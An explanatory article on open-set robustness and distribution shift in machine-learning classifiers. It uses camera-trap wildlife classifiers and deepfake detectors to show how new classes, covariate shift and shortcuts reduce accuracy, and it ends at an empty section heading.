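# Open-set robustness: how AI models handle real-world inputs their training did not cover

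## What open-set conditions are

Open-set robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working when some inputs are of kinds its training did not cover. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which are programs that take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list, where each label stands for a class. Developers build a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until it returns the right labels for a large collection of examples, the training set. They then count its errors on a separate collection, the test set, to estimate how well it will do in use.

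That forecast rests on two assumptions. The first is that the inputs in use have the same distribution as the training and test sets, meaning that each combination of input and label turns up about as often. Those two sets usually share a distribution because developers split them from the same dataset. The second, called the closed-set assumption, is that every input in use belongs to a known class, meaning one on the model's list of labels. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates it with a model for cats and dogs, which could classify everything correctly only if the world contained nothing else. Conditions are open-set wherever inputs from unknown classes can appear.

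Some writers treat the two assumptions as one. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "closed-set assumption" for the shared distribution itself. It helps to separate the two because the distribution can change even when no new classes appear. For example, a camera may photograph only familiar animals and still produce pictures unlike any in the training set because it has snowed. New classes can't appear without a change in distribution, though, since inputs from the training distribution contain only known classes.

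A nature reserve might set out motion-triggered cameras and train a classifier on ten species. The cameras also photograph porcupines, which are not among the ten. The classifier can only answer with one of its ten labels, so it mislabels each porcupine as one of those species. If it picks hyena, the porcupine is added to the hyena count.

In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues trained a classifier on ten classes of African animals, including elephant, lion and hyena, and treated about 25 others, such as zebra, giraffe and aardvark, as unknown. Their test data held 79,820 pictures of known classes and 268,957 of unknown ones, more than three times as many. Even SpeciesNet, the largest wildlife classifier they discuss, covers about 2,000 species, so any other species would still belong to an unknown class.

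The term "open-set" also has a looser use in the same field. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) uses it for a test in which the classifier must choose among 1,096 candidate classes instead of only those expected at one camera. This test is harder, but the set is still closed because every animal in it belongs to one of the 1,096 classes.

### Open space and the risk of labelling it

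Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). In their account, a classifier turns an image into a list of d numbers, called features, which fix a point in a d-dimensional space. The training images occupy some parts of that space. The rest, far from any training example, is called open space, and the developer has no good basis for assigning any label there.

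Many classifiers label open space anyway. A linear classifier for lions puts a flat boundary between the lion pictures and the others, and everything on the lion side counts as a lion, however far it lies from any lion in the training set. Scheirer and colleagues measure the exposure with a quantity they call open space risk:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here x is a point in feature space, and f is the recognition function, equal to 1 where the classifier returns "lion" and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space. S is a large ball that contains both the open space and all the lion training examples, which keeps the volumes finite. Each integral measures the volume labelled "lion", so the ratio is the share of lion-labelled space that lies far from the training data.

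For a linear classifier this share is very large. Scheirer and colleagues put the training data in a ball of radius r, draw a larger ball of radius R around the same centre, and count everything between the two as open space. If the classifier labels half of the larger ball "lion", the risk in d dimensions is 1 − (r/R)^d. When R is twice r, the risk is 0.75 in two dimensions and 0.999 in ten.

Open-set recognition, in their definition, means finding the function f that makes the following sum as small as possible:

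R_O(f) + λ_r R_E(f(V ∪ K))

V is the set of training examples of the class of interest, here lions, and K is the set of training examples of other known classes. R_E, the empirical risk, measures the errors that f makes on those examples. The constant λ_r sets how much weight training errors get relative to open space risk. The developer also fixes in advance the family of functions, H, from which f must come. The sum includes no examples of unknown classes, which appear only in testing, so open space risk stands in for them during training. The main attraction of the definition is that a developer can minimise the sum without any pictures of unknown classes, such as porcupines.

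Much then depends on H. A function that returned "lion" only for points extremely close to the lion pictures in the training set would make no training errors and label no open space, so both terms would be zero, yet it would reject nearly every new lion. Only the choice of H can rule out such a function. The definition also sets no distance at which open space begins, and volume is a crude measure of danger, since unknown animals may be concentrated in a small part of the space. Scheirer and colleagues present their ratio as one possibility among several. They left out class frequencies because nobody knows them for unknown classes.

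Later work has adjusted the ratio in two ways. The original covers a single class of interest, and *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) extends it to many by counting all the open space that carries any known label. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaces volume with probability. It defines risk as the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts, divided by the sum of that share and the share of known inputs it accepts. A system that accepts 95% of known inputs and 20% of unknown ones has a risk of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95), or about 0.17. A test can estimate this figure directly, whereas volumes in many dimensions are hard to estimate. But the test needs a sample of unknown inputs, and the figure holds only for unknowns like those in the sample.

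### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a number for how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are those the system has to identify, training classes are those with examples in the training set, and testing classes are all those that appear in testing, including the known ones. The wildlife classifier has 10 training classes and the same 10 as targets. If 40 species appear in testing, the fraction is 20/50, or 0.4. Its square root is 0.63, so openness is 0.37. If only the original 10 appear, the fraction is 20/20 and openness is 0, which means the problem is closed. Scheirer and colleagues took the square root so that openness would rise gradually. Doubling the unknown species from 30 to 60 raises it from 0.37 to 0.50. The African test of Huo and colleagues, with 10 known and about 25 unknown classes, has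 an openness of 0.33.

*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) points out that the formula can give a negative openness. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, the result is about −0.05. The paper replaces the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes, which gives 0.11 for the same case. The wildlife classifier's openness does not change, because its target and training classes are the same.

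A more serious limit is that openness only counts classes. Thirty unknown species of antelope and thirty unknown makes of truck both give 0.37, though an antelope is far easier to mistake for a wildebeest. Researchers call unknown inputs that closely resemble the known classes near unknowns, and the rest far unknowns. Huo and colleagues deliberately chose near unknowns, noting that a giraffe's spotted coat can look like a leopard's under some lighting. Openness also ignores how often the unknown classes appear, so a species that passes the camera once a year counts as much as one that passes every night. And nobody can count the testing classes outside an experiment, so openness is better suited to describing a test than a real reserve.

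### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

The reserve's old photographs may include things that the classifier is not meant to name, such as cattle and rangers' trucks, and the developers can add these to the training set as examples of "none of the ten". Inputs like these, which appear in training but are of no interest, are called known unknowns. Unknown unknowns are inputs from classes that were absent from training. Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, brought both terms to face recognition, where the known unknowns are people whom the system has on file but is not looking for, and the unknown unknowns are strangers.

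The distinction matters because developers can train on known unknowns. These inputs belong in K in the definition above, and a developer can use them to add an explicit "other" class. The definition doesn't guarantee that an "other" class built from cattle and trucks will also catch a porcupine. Geng and colleagues add a final category, unknown known classes, for which the developer has no pictures but does have a description, such as a list of markings. Papers also differ in how they use these terms. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses "known unknowns" to mean inputs for which a model cannot make a confident prediction, whether or not the training set contained anything like them.

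### Ways in which a distribution can shift

A new class is only one way that real-world data can differ from the training set. Researchers usually classify these differences by treating the data as pairs of an input x and a label y and identifying which probabilities change. P(x) is how often an input occurs, P(y) is how often a class occurs, P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x|y) describes how inputs vary within a class. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses these probabilities to describe covariate, label and concept shift, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the presence of classes that were absent in training.

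| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the wildlife camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The inputs, P(x) | The label for a given input, P(y\|x) | Snow covers the reserve; a buffalo is still a buffalo |
| Label | The class frequencies, P(y) | The look of each class, P(x\|y) | A migration takes wildebeest from a tenth of the pictures to half |
| Semantic | The set of classes | The meaning of the old labels | A porcupine walks past |
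| Concept | The label for a given input, P(y\|x) | The inputs, P(x) | Biologists split one species into two, and old pictures need new labels |

Of the four shifts, only semantic shift makes conditions open-set. Covariate and label shift break the assumption of a shared distribution but leave the list of classes complete. However, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "label shift" as another name for semantic shift.

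Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish semantic from covariate shift by which attributes of an image change. Semantic shift changes attributes that determine the category, such as the shape of a beak, which helps to identify a bird's species. Covariate shift changes attributes that can vary without changing the correct label, such as the background. Their example is a self-driving car whose vision system has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift because it belongs to a new category, while at night the system faces a covariate shift and may do worse even though the categories are familiar.

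### Neighbouring tasks, and the buffalo in the fog

A model doing open-set recognition must correctly label every input from a known class and also reject every input from an unknown class. Three related tasks also involve rejecting inputs, and researchers often confuse them.

The oldest is classification with a reject option, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a dim picture that gets 0.55 for lion and 0.45 for hyena is sent to a human. The rule handles doubt between known classes but not unknown animals such as porcupines, because the probabilities of the ten known species always add up to 1. A porcupine can get 0.99 for hyena and be accepted. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Extreme Value Machine*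 that the correct probabilities would have to include the unknown classes, which nobody can model without data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, use "reject option" more broadly, to cover both ambiguity rejection, as in the lion-or-hyena case, and novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data.

Anomaly detection treats everything normal as a single group. An anomaly detector at the reserve would flag the porcupine but would not tell a lion from an elephant. Salehi and colleagues note that the training data can contain some unlabelled anomalies. Depending on the application, an anomaly may be a new kind of object or only a change in appearance, such as a surface defect on a factory part.

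Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For classifiers, Yang and colleagues regard it as in effect the same problem as open-set recognition, but tested differently. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while researchers in OOD detection take the unknowns from a second dataset. This equivalence holds as long as "distribution" means the distribution of classes. Taken literally, the term also covers other differences in the data, which cause problems.

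If all the training pictures show clear days, a picture of a buffalo in thick fog is out of distribution. Buffalo is one of the ten known species, though, so the right output is still "buffalo". A system that rejects the picture makes a mistake by the standard of open-set recognition, although an anomaly detector designed to report bad viewing conditions would be right to flag it. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a blurry picture of a dog, and Huo and colleagues make it about infrared pictures, taken at night, of species the classifier has seen only by day. Huo and colleagues conclude that running an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector first and then classifying whatever passes will not always amount to open-set recognition.

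Researchers disagree about what OOD detectors should do with familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), earlier work either left these inputs out of the tests or counted them as OOD, which conflicts with the general aim of building models that cope with unfamiliar conditions. A reserve that wants to count its buffalo in all weathers, for example, needs a model that can do this. But the paper allows that in high-risk work, such as classifying medical images, a developer may prefer a model that refuses anything unlike its training data.

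Existing detectors may not be able to reject new classes without also rejecting altered pictures of known ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared how seven detection algorithms scored pictures of new classes and pictures of known classes under covariate shift, including artificially corrupted pictures. With all seven, a threshold strict enough to reject a large share of the new-class pictures also rejected a large share of the altered pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

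## Which training assumptions real-world data breaks

Developers train a classifier by searching for the settings that give the lowest average error on the training set. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain that this works when the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each combination of input and label, is the same in training and in use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

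P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Covariate shift changes P(x), concept shift changes P(y|x), and label shift changes P(y). A new class also changes P(y), because a label that had zero probability in training now has a positive one.

A low average error can hide a high error on part of the data. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write the average error as a sum over groups of inputs:

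R = Σ π_G R_G

Here π_G is the share of the data that belongs to group G, and R_G is the error rate within that group. Suppose 95% of the reserve's training photos were taken during the day, with an error rate of 2%, and 5% were taken at night, with an error rate of 40%. The average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%, or 3.9%. At a site where three quarters of the photos are taken at night, the same classifier is wrong 30.5% of the time. Training does little to prevent this, because eliminating every error on the night photos would lower the average by only 2 points.

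A group missing from the training set has no weight in the average training error, so the model's error rate on that group could be as high as 100% without changing the average. More test data from the same source would not reveal the problem, because the group is missing there too. Developers also can't always list in advance the groups that will matter. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the relevant groups of patients changed with new variants, vaccination and treatments.

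### Changes in appearance

A new camera model, a new site, snow or heavier image compression changes the pixels of a photo but not the species it shows. A classifier that had learned the correct P(y|x) for every possible picture would still give correct probabilities under such a covariate shift. Real classifiers learn it only for pictures like those in the training set, and their answers for other pictures depend on how they extrapolate.

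Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, isolated one such change, the switch between daytime colour and night-time infrared pictures. Their dataset holds 12,642 pictures from motion-triggered cameras in three regions of Japan, about three quarters of them infrared. A classifier trained on daytime colour pictures recognised 63% of the sika deer in infrared pictures, and one trained on infrared pictures recognised 75% of the deer in daytime pictures. The researchers scored only deer, so a change in the mix of species cannot explain the misses.

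### Changes in class frequencies

Suppose a detector for one species flags 90% of the photos that show it and 5% of those that do not. The developers test it on 1,000 photos, half of which show the species. It flags 450 of the 500 photos with the animal and 25 of the 500 without, so 95% of its flags (450 of 475) are right. On the reserve, only 2% of photos show the species. Out of 1,000 photos there, the detector flags 18 of the 20 with the animal and 49 of the 980 without, so only 27% of its flags (18 of 67) are right.

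Because P(x|y) has not changed, the detector still catches 90% of the animals and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other photos. Its accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94.9% because it does better on photos without the animal, which now make up a larger share of the data.

Each flag multiplies the odds that the animal is present by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. It raises even odds to 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 only to 18 to 49. A ranger who knows how often the animal now appears can therefore correct for the change, provided the 90% detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate still hold.

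Class frequencies at a single camera can change a lot in a month or so. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* divides the photos from 546 cameras into intervals of at least 30 days and adds up the absolute changes in each species' share from one interval to the next. This total averaged 0.77 at one camera, so about 39% of an interval's photos would have to show a different species to match the next interval's mix. At another camera, it averaged 0.12.

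### Changes in what a label means, and new classes

The meaning of a label can depend on who applies it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports that some ecologists label every frame in a burst of camera-trap photos with the same animal, even frames the animal has already left. Others label each frame separately and mark those frames as empty. A classifier trained on one team's labels and tested on the other's faces a concept shift, because the same picture can have a different correct label. Making the classifier more robust to fog or new cameras would not fix this mismatch.

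For new classes, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, write the distribution in use as a mixture:

P_use(x, y) = (1 − α) P_known(x, y) + α P_new(x)

The number α is the share of inputs that come from the new class. A closed-set classifier gets all of them wrong. If it is right on 95% of known animals and porcupines make up a fifth of the photos, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95%, or 76%. P_known can also differ from the training distribution, so the photos of known animals may change at the same time as porcupines appear.

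### Shortcut learning

An animal classifier can reach a low error on laboratory data through shortcut learning, which means using a feature that has nothing to do with the animal. If most of the buffalo in the training set stand at one waterhole, the water predicts "buffalo" about as well as the horns do. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) links shortcut learning to neural networks' bias towards features that are simple to fit, such as background textures and watermarks. Its examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A pneumonia detector relied on markers that differed between hospitals. The test data often contain the same tag or snow, so the shortcut also raises the test score, and the fault appears only on pictures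 without it.

Yu and colleagues reproduce a small model that makes the mechanism explicit. The task is to predict a number y from two others: v, a cause of y, and s, a by-product of y.

v = noise with variance E²
y = v + noise with variance E²
s = y + noise with variance 1

The value of E differs from place to place. The rule "predict that y equals v" is sound everywhere, but training finds a different rule, because the average squared error is lowest when v has a weight of 1/(1 + E²) and s has a weight of E²/(1 + E²). If E is 3 in the laboratory, s gets a weight of 0.9, and the error is 0.9, compared with 9 for a predictor that uses v alone. Where E is 0.1, the same weights give an error of 0.81, which is about forty times the error of 0.02 from guessing zero every time. The predictor that uses v alone has an error of 0.01 there.

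Camera-trap classifiers can easily learn to rely on the background, because a fixed camera photographs the same scene every time. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on photos from ten cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on photos from those cameras and nine others in the same region. It mislabelled 19% of the photos from familiar cameras and 41% of those from new ones. When they cropped the photos to the animals and trained again, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%.

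Cropping out most of the background clearly helped, but the error at new cameras was still more than twice the error at familiar ones, so the background is probably not the whole explanation. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of cameras, so label shift is an unlikely cause. Lighting and camera angle also vary between sites and may account for some of the remaining gap.

### Underspecification

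If horns and water predict "buffalo" equally well in the laboratory data, a classifier may learn to rely on either. Researchers call this underspecification. Which feature the classifier learns may depend only on the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. A classifier that relies on water gets the same test score as one that relies on horns, but it fails at a site without the waterhole.

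Koh and colleagues found signs that a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data can vary widely between training runs. They trained the same species classifier three times, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.3 points on photos from familiar cameras and 2.5 points on photos from new ones. They also trained a tumour classifier ten times and tested it at two hospitals outside the training set. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 3.1 points at the first hospital and 6.4 at the second, partly because they stopped each run at the point where it did best at the first hospital. Some runs did well everywhere, but there was no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation data.

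The effect is not universal. Across eight of the ten WILDS datasets, the average standard deviation was only slightly higher on unfamiliar data (2.6 points) than on familiar data (2.0 points). Koh and colleagues suggest that the variety of sites in their training sets may have helped. A camera-trap classifier trained at 243 sites is less likely than one trained at ten to rely on a background feature, such as a waterhole, to identify a species.

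### How laboratory data become narrow

Much of the narrowness of training data comes from how people collect and clean it. Beery and colleagues note that photographers favour well-lit, well-focused pictures with the subject centred. The standard image datasets also hold similar numbers of pictures per class, although classes are not equally common in nature. Motion-triggered cameras remove the photographer's choices, but researchers still make choices afterwards.

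*Lessons and Open Questions* studies realistic deployment, but its dataset includes only images that contain a single species and in which an automatic detector was more than 80% confident it had found an animal. It also sets aside species with fewer than ten pictures in an interval and analyses them separately. These steps are reasonable, since an image-level label, for example, cannot show which of two animals is which. But animals that the detector can barely find are also likely to be hard to identify, and the reserve's cameras will keep photographing them.

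Dropping ambiguous pictures makes the task easier even for experts. Inoshita and colleagues had two experts independently label the same 1,000 pictures. The experts agreed on 78% of all the pictures, but on 95% of the 639 that both had assigned to a species. In the most common disagreement, one expert labelled a picture "unknown" and the other labelled it "sika deer". A test set of only those 639 would make any classifier look more accurate than it would be in use, where pictures like the other 361 would still turn up.

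Test results also depend on how researchers split the data. A camera takes several nearly identical frames each time an animal triggers it. If researchers assign frames to the training and test sets at random, many test pictures will have a near-copy in the training set. Inoshita and colleagues avoided this by keeping frames from the same site together if they were taken no more than 120 seconds apart. The same backgrounds still appear in both sets, however, unless researchers split the data by site. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a study of Parks Canada photos in which the best model's accuracy was 95.6% on photos from the sites used in training but only 68.7% on photos from other sites.

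Photos from the same camera also change over time. Beery and colleagues found that separating training and test photos by a single cut-off date made the test harder, because the vegetation and the mix of species changed with the seasons. For cameras already seen in training, they therefore took training photos from even days and test photos from odd days. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of a new site, but a reserve that trains a classifier this year and uses it next year has, in effect, a single cut-off date.

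Some developers now state these limits. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for 31 classes of British wildlife photos, warns that the model's strong scores do not show that it will work at a new site, with a new camera or in a new season. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) calls for tests at unseen sites before anyone relies on such a model.

### Familiar and new sites, from WILDS to 2026

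WILDS, which Koh and colleagues released in 2020, was an early attempt to measure these losses in a standard way. It collects ten datasets with real-world shifts across cameras, hospitals, countries and users. The camera-trap task has 203,029 photos from 323 cameras in several countries, with 182 classes, including "empty". Koh and colleagues trained a classifier on photos from 243 of the cameras, then tested it on photos the same cameras took on other days and on photos from 48 new cameras.

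The main measure was macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for all species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common turkey. A species' F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most pictures of that species and is usually right when it names it. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 at familiar cameras to 31.0 at new ones, while accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%.

Accuracy depends mostly on the common classes, and about a third of all the photos are empty. On another group of 32 new cameras, accuracy was only 62.7%, partly because fewer of their photos were empty. Accuracy differed more between the two groups of new cameras than between the first group and the familiar cameras, so a single figure for new cameras is only a rough guide. Koh and colleagues also removed test photos of any class that was absent from training, so their scores measure only the harm done by changes in the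 known classes.

The classifier in that test is old, but newer models also lose accuracy at new sites. Inoshita and colleagues trained classifiers for five species on two of their three Japanese regions and tested them on the third. Classifiers using image features from BioCLIP, a model trained on pictures of living things, were 84% accurate in Mie, 82% in Shizuoka and 59% in Wakayama. Those using features from DINOv2, a stronger general-purpose model, reached 98%, 96% and 80%. The DINOv2 features raised accuracy in every region, but Wakayama was still 16 points below the average of the other two.

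Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the data, whatever the model. Most of the loss seems to come from the shift between regions, since another of their results suggests that the Wakayama pictures are not especially hard in themselves. When the training set included other cameras in Wakayama, a fully retrained classifier scored between 78% and 98% at the camera left out. The same kind of classifier scored 73% in Wakayama when trained without any pictures from there.

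### Several shifts at once

Identifying the responsible shift is much harder. Wakayama has different scenery and a different mix of species, with many deer and wild boar, whereas raccoon dogs dominate in Mie. The equipment differs too, since the images from Mie are still photos and the rest come from video. To test the effect of equipment, Inoshita and colleagues used only the two video regions, and accuracy was 53% in Wakayama and 84% in Shizuoka. The difference between photos and video is therefore not the main cause, but the test doesn't separate the effects of scenery and species mix. Either could explain why the classifier labelled some hares, boar and raccoon dogs in Wakayama as sika deer with 97% to 99% confidence.

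Unknown species were also hardest to spot in Wakayama. Inoshita and colleagues compared the classifier's confidence on known and unknown species within each region. A random picture of a known species got higher confidence than one of an unknown species 96% of the time in Mie and 84% in Shizuoka, but only 66% in Wakayama, compared with 50% expected by chance.

*Lessons and Open Questions* describes how shifts also coincide at a single camera, where vegetation, light, weather and the mix of species all change over the months. A pretrained model with no training at the individual sites scored above 90% at 161 of the 546 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

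Two shifts can reduce performance more together than either does alone. In the WILDS task of identifying land use from satellite images, Koh and colleagues found that the classifier's performance differed between world regions only when the test images came from later years than the training images. With product reviews, however, testing on new users did not widen the performance gaps between groups.

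A method that works for one shift may fail when another occurs with it. The ranger's correction for a rare species relies on the 90% and 5% rates, and fog could change both. Chaudhari and colleagues prove a similar result for new classes. When only the frequencies of the known classes change, a certain condition is enough for a method to learn to identify a new class. If the known classes can also change in appearance, that condition is no longer enough, and every method does no better than guessing in some cases, even where a perfect classifier exists. Their own method needs stronger assumptions. Some classifier must separate the new class perfectly from the known ones, and any picture of a known animal that can occur in use must also have been possible in training. If all the training photos were taken in summer, the first snowfall would break the second assumption.

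## How much performance is lost: deepfake detectors and clinical models

A deepfake is a picture, video or audio recording made or altered with AI, often to show a person doing or saying something they didn't. A deepfake detector is a classifier that labels material "real" or "fake". Companies and hobbyists keep releasing new generators, the programs that produce deepfakes, so detectors keep receiving material unlike their training data.

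A new generator changes what fakes look like, but it does not add an unknown class for a deepfake detector. Its pictures are still fake, so the detector should label them as fake rather than reject them as unknown. A classifier that names the generator behind each picture would meet an unknown class whenever a new generator came out. The two problems are similar in practice because a detector often learns the traces of particular generators, and a new one may leave different traces.

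### Fakes from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had come across in 2024 and suspected of being fake. Some items came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that opened first to journalists and fact-checkers and later to the public. Others were posts that users on X had flagged. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items by tracing their sources, reading fact-checkers' articles and looking for signs such as lips out of step with speech. They left out items they could not confirm as real or fake.

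The main measure was AUROC, or AUC, which here is the probability that a random fake gets a higher "fake" score than a random real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source detectors each for video, audio and images, and compared the results with those detectors' results on the datasets in the papers that introduced them. On average, AUROC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

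These are relative falls, and they are worse than they may sound, because a detector that falls 50% from a perfect score does no better than guessing. The three image detectors fell from an average of 0.97 to 0.54. The percentage given for video looks too high, because the scores that Chandra and colleagues report for the three video detectors average 0.93 before and 0.55 after, a fall of 41%.

People mostly submit media that they cannot judge for themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample of social media posts. It is therefore a reasonable test of how a detector would do on the doubtful cases that people want checked, but not of how often the detector would err on everything a platform hosts.

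The new dataset differed from the old ones in several ways, and the researchers looked for traits associated with errors. Two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer family of generators that includes OpenAI's Sora. Further training on part of the new dataset, which included other diffusion videos, narrowed the gap to 5.4%. This suggests that most of the gap came from the detectors' unfamiliarity with diffusion videos.

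Other gaps remained after the same training. Video detectors were still about 17% less accurate on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, perhaps because most of them treat a fake video as fake throughout. Audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which is easy for a forger to add, and 35% less accurate on silent clips. A silent clip contains neither a real voice nor a fake one, so the detectors had no label for it, and it is the closest thing in the collection to an unknown class.

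### Unseen generators

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, studied wholly synthetic images rather than altered photographs. They ran 16 published detection methods, in 23 ready-made versions, on 12 datasets covering 291 generators. They did no retraining and kept every threshold at 0.5, as a newsroom that downloads a detector might.

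The best method, Community Forensics, averaged 75.0% accuracy and the worst 37.5%. (Its average is 78.0% in a table that leaves out two of its versions.) Results also depended heavily on the dataset. The SAFE detector was right 99.8% of the time on one dataset and 3.2% on another, and for some pairs of datasets, the detectors' rankings were almost unrelated.

Detectors were least accurate on images from recent generators. Averaged over all the detectors, accuracy was 18% on Firefly v4, 21% on Flux Dev and 24% on Midjourney v7, compared with 87% on ProGAN, a much older generator. Average accuracy fell from about 79% for generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% for those released in 2024. Detectors varied widely, however. A few were still almost perfect on many recent generators, while others missed nearly everything.

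A comparison by release year can't show that the generator itself is the cause, because images from newer generators also come from different datasets, with different subjects and file formats. A cleaner comparison uses three versions of the AIDE detector, each trained on different fakes. All three scored above 98% on the established GenImage dataset. On images from a more recent collection of 46 generators, their scores ranged over about 50 points, and the version trained only on ProGAN fakes nearly collapsed. The three versions share a design and were tested on the same images, so the difference must come from the training data.

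Some of the accuracy is lost because the threshold no longer suits the new data. Ren and colleagues found several cases where a detector's AUROC was above 0.8 but its accuracy was below 50%. Such a detector still ranks most fakes above most real pictures, but the scores of both have moved to the same side of the 0.5 threshold. A user with some labelled examples from the new source could recover much of the accuracy by moving the threshold, without retraining the detector.

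Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, found the same thing in commercial products. On 100 deliberately difficult images, TruthScan had an AUROC of 0.92 but flagged only 28 of the 79 fakes and none of the 21 real images. The best product, Neural Defend, caught 77 of the 78 fakes it gave a verdict on and wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 real images. Because the test has so few images, especially real ones, it is better at exposing weaknesses than at estimating accuracy in use.

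### Resizing, recompression and re-photographing

Detectors rarely receive an image as the generator made it. Social media platforms shrink and compress images, which removes fine detail that many detectors depend on. This detail includes the faint, regular patterns that some generators leave when they enlarge a small image.

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, separated the effect of image processing from that of new generators by testing detectors on the same pictures before and after processing. They took 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images and sent each through messaging and social platforms between two and six times. They also copied the pictures by printing and scanning them, or by photographing them on paper, on a screen or from a projector. The detectors had been trained on part of the dataset, so unfamiliar subjects and generators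 should explain little of any loss in performance.

The table gives the share of AI-generated images that four of the 17 detectors caught.

| Detector | Original | After sharing | After printing, scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

Of the 17 detectors, SAFE caught the most fakes among the original images but the fewest after sharing. It labelled almost every shared image real, so its accuracy on real pictures rose from 88% to 99%. Fourteen of the 17 detectors caught fewer fakes after sharing, and 16 caught fewer after printing, scanning or re-photographing. DIRE's results show that a detector that withstands one kind of processing may not withstand another.

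Li and colleagues found that people have the same difficulty. Their 192 volunteers were about 14 points less accurate on the shared pictures and on the re-photographed or scanned ones. After practicing briefly on a couple of examples, they did clearly better on both kinds.

Training detectors on distorted images helps. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 42 image generators and 36 kinds of processing, from blur to attacks that erase watermarks. Half of the test images had gone through one to five of these processing steps in a row. The winning team trained on long chains of distortions and had an AUROC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on distorted ones. The ninth-place team was almost as good on clean images, at 0.995, but scored only 0.834 on distorted ones. On distorted images, the winner's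 detector rated a random real image as more likely to be fake than a random fake one about 3% of the time, compared with 17% for the ninth-place team's.

The high clean scores are weaker evidence of performance on unseen generators. The organisers kept most of the newer generators out of the official training set, but teams could add their own data. The winners used millions of images, including output from recent commercial systems such as GPT-Image and Nano-banana-pro.

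Scores were lower in a related contest on altered faces. Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, supplied only 1,000 training images, though teams could again use other public data. The winning team, which came ninth in the other contest, had an AUROC of 0.917 on a private test set. Another team's score fell from 0.923 on the public test set to 0.869 on the private one, which added another method of making fakes and two more kinds of image damage. Because these were added together, the fall can't be attributed to either.

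### Shortcuts in the training data

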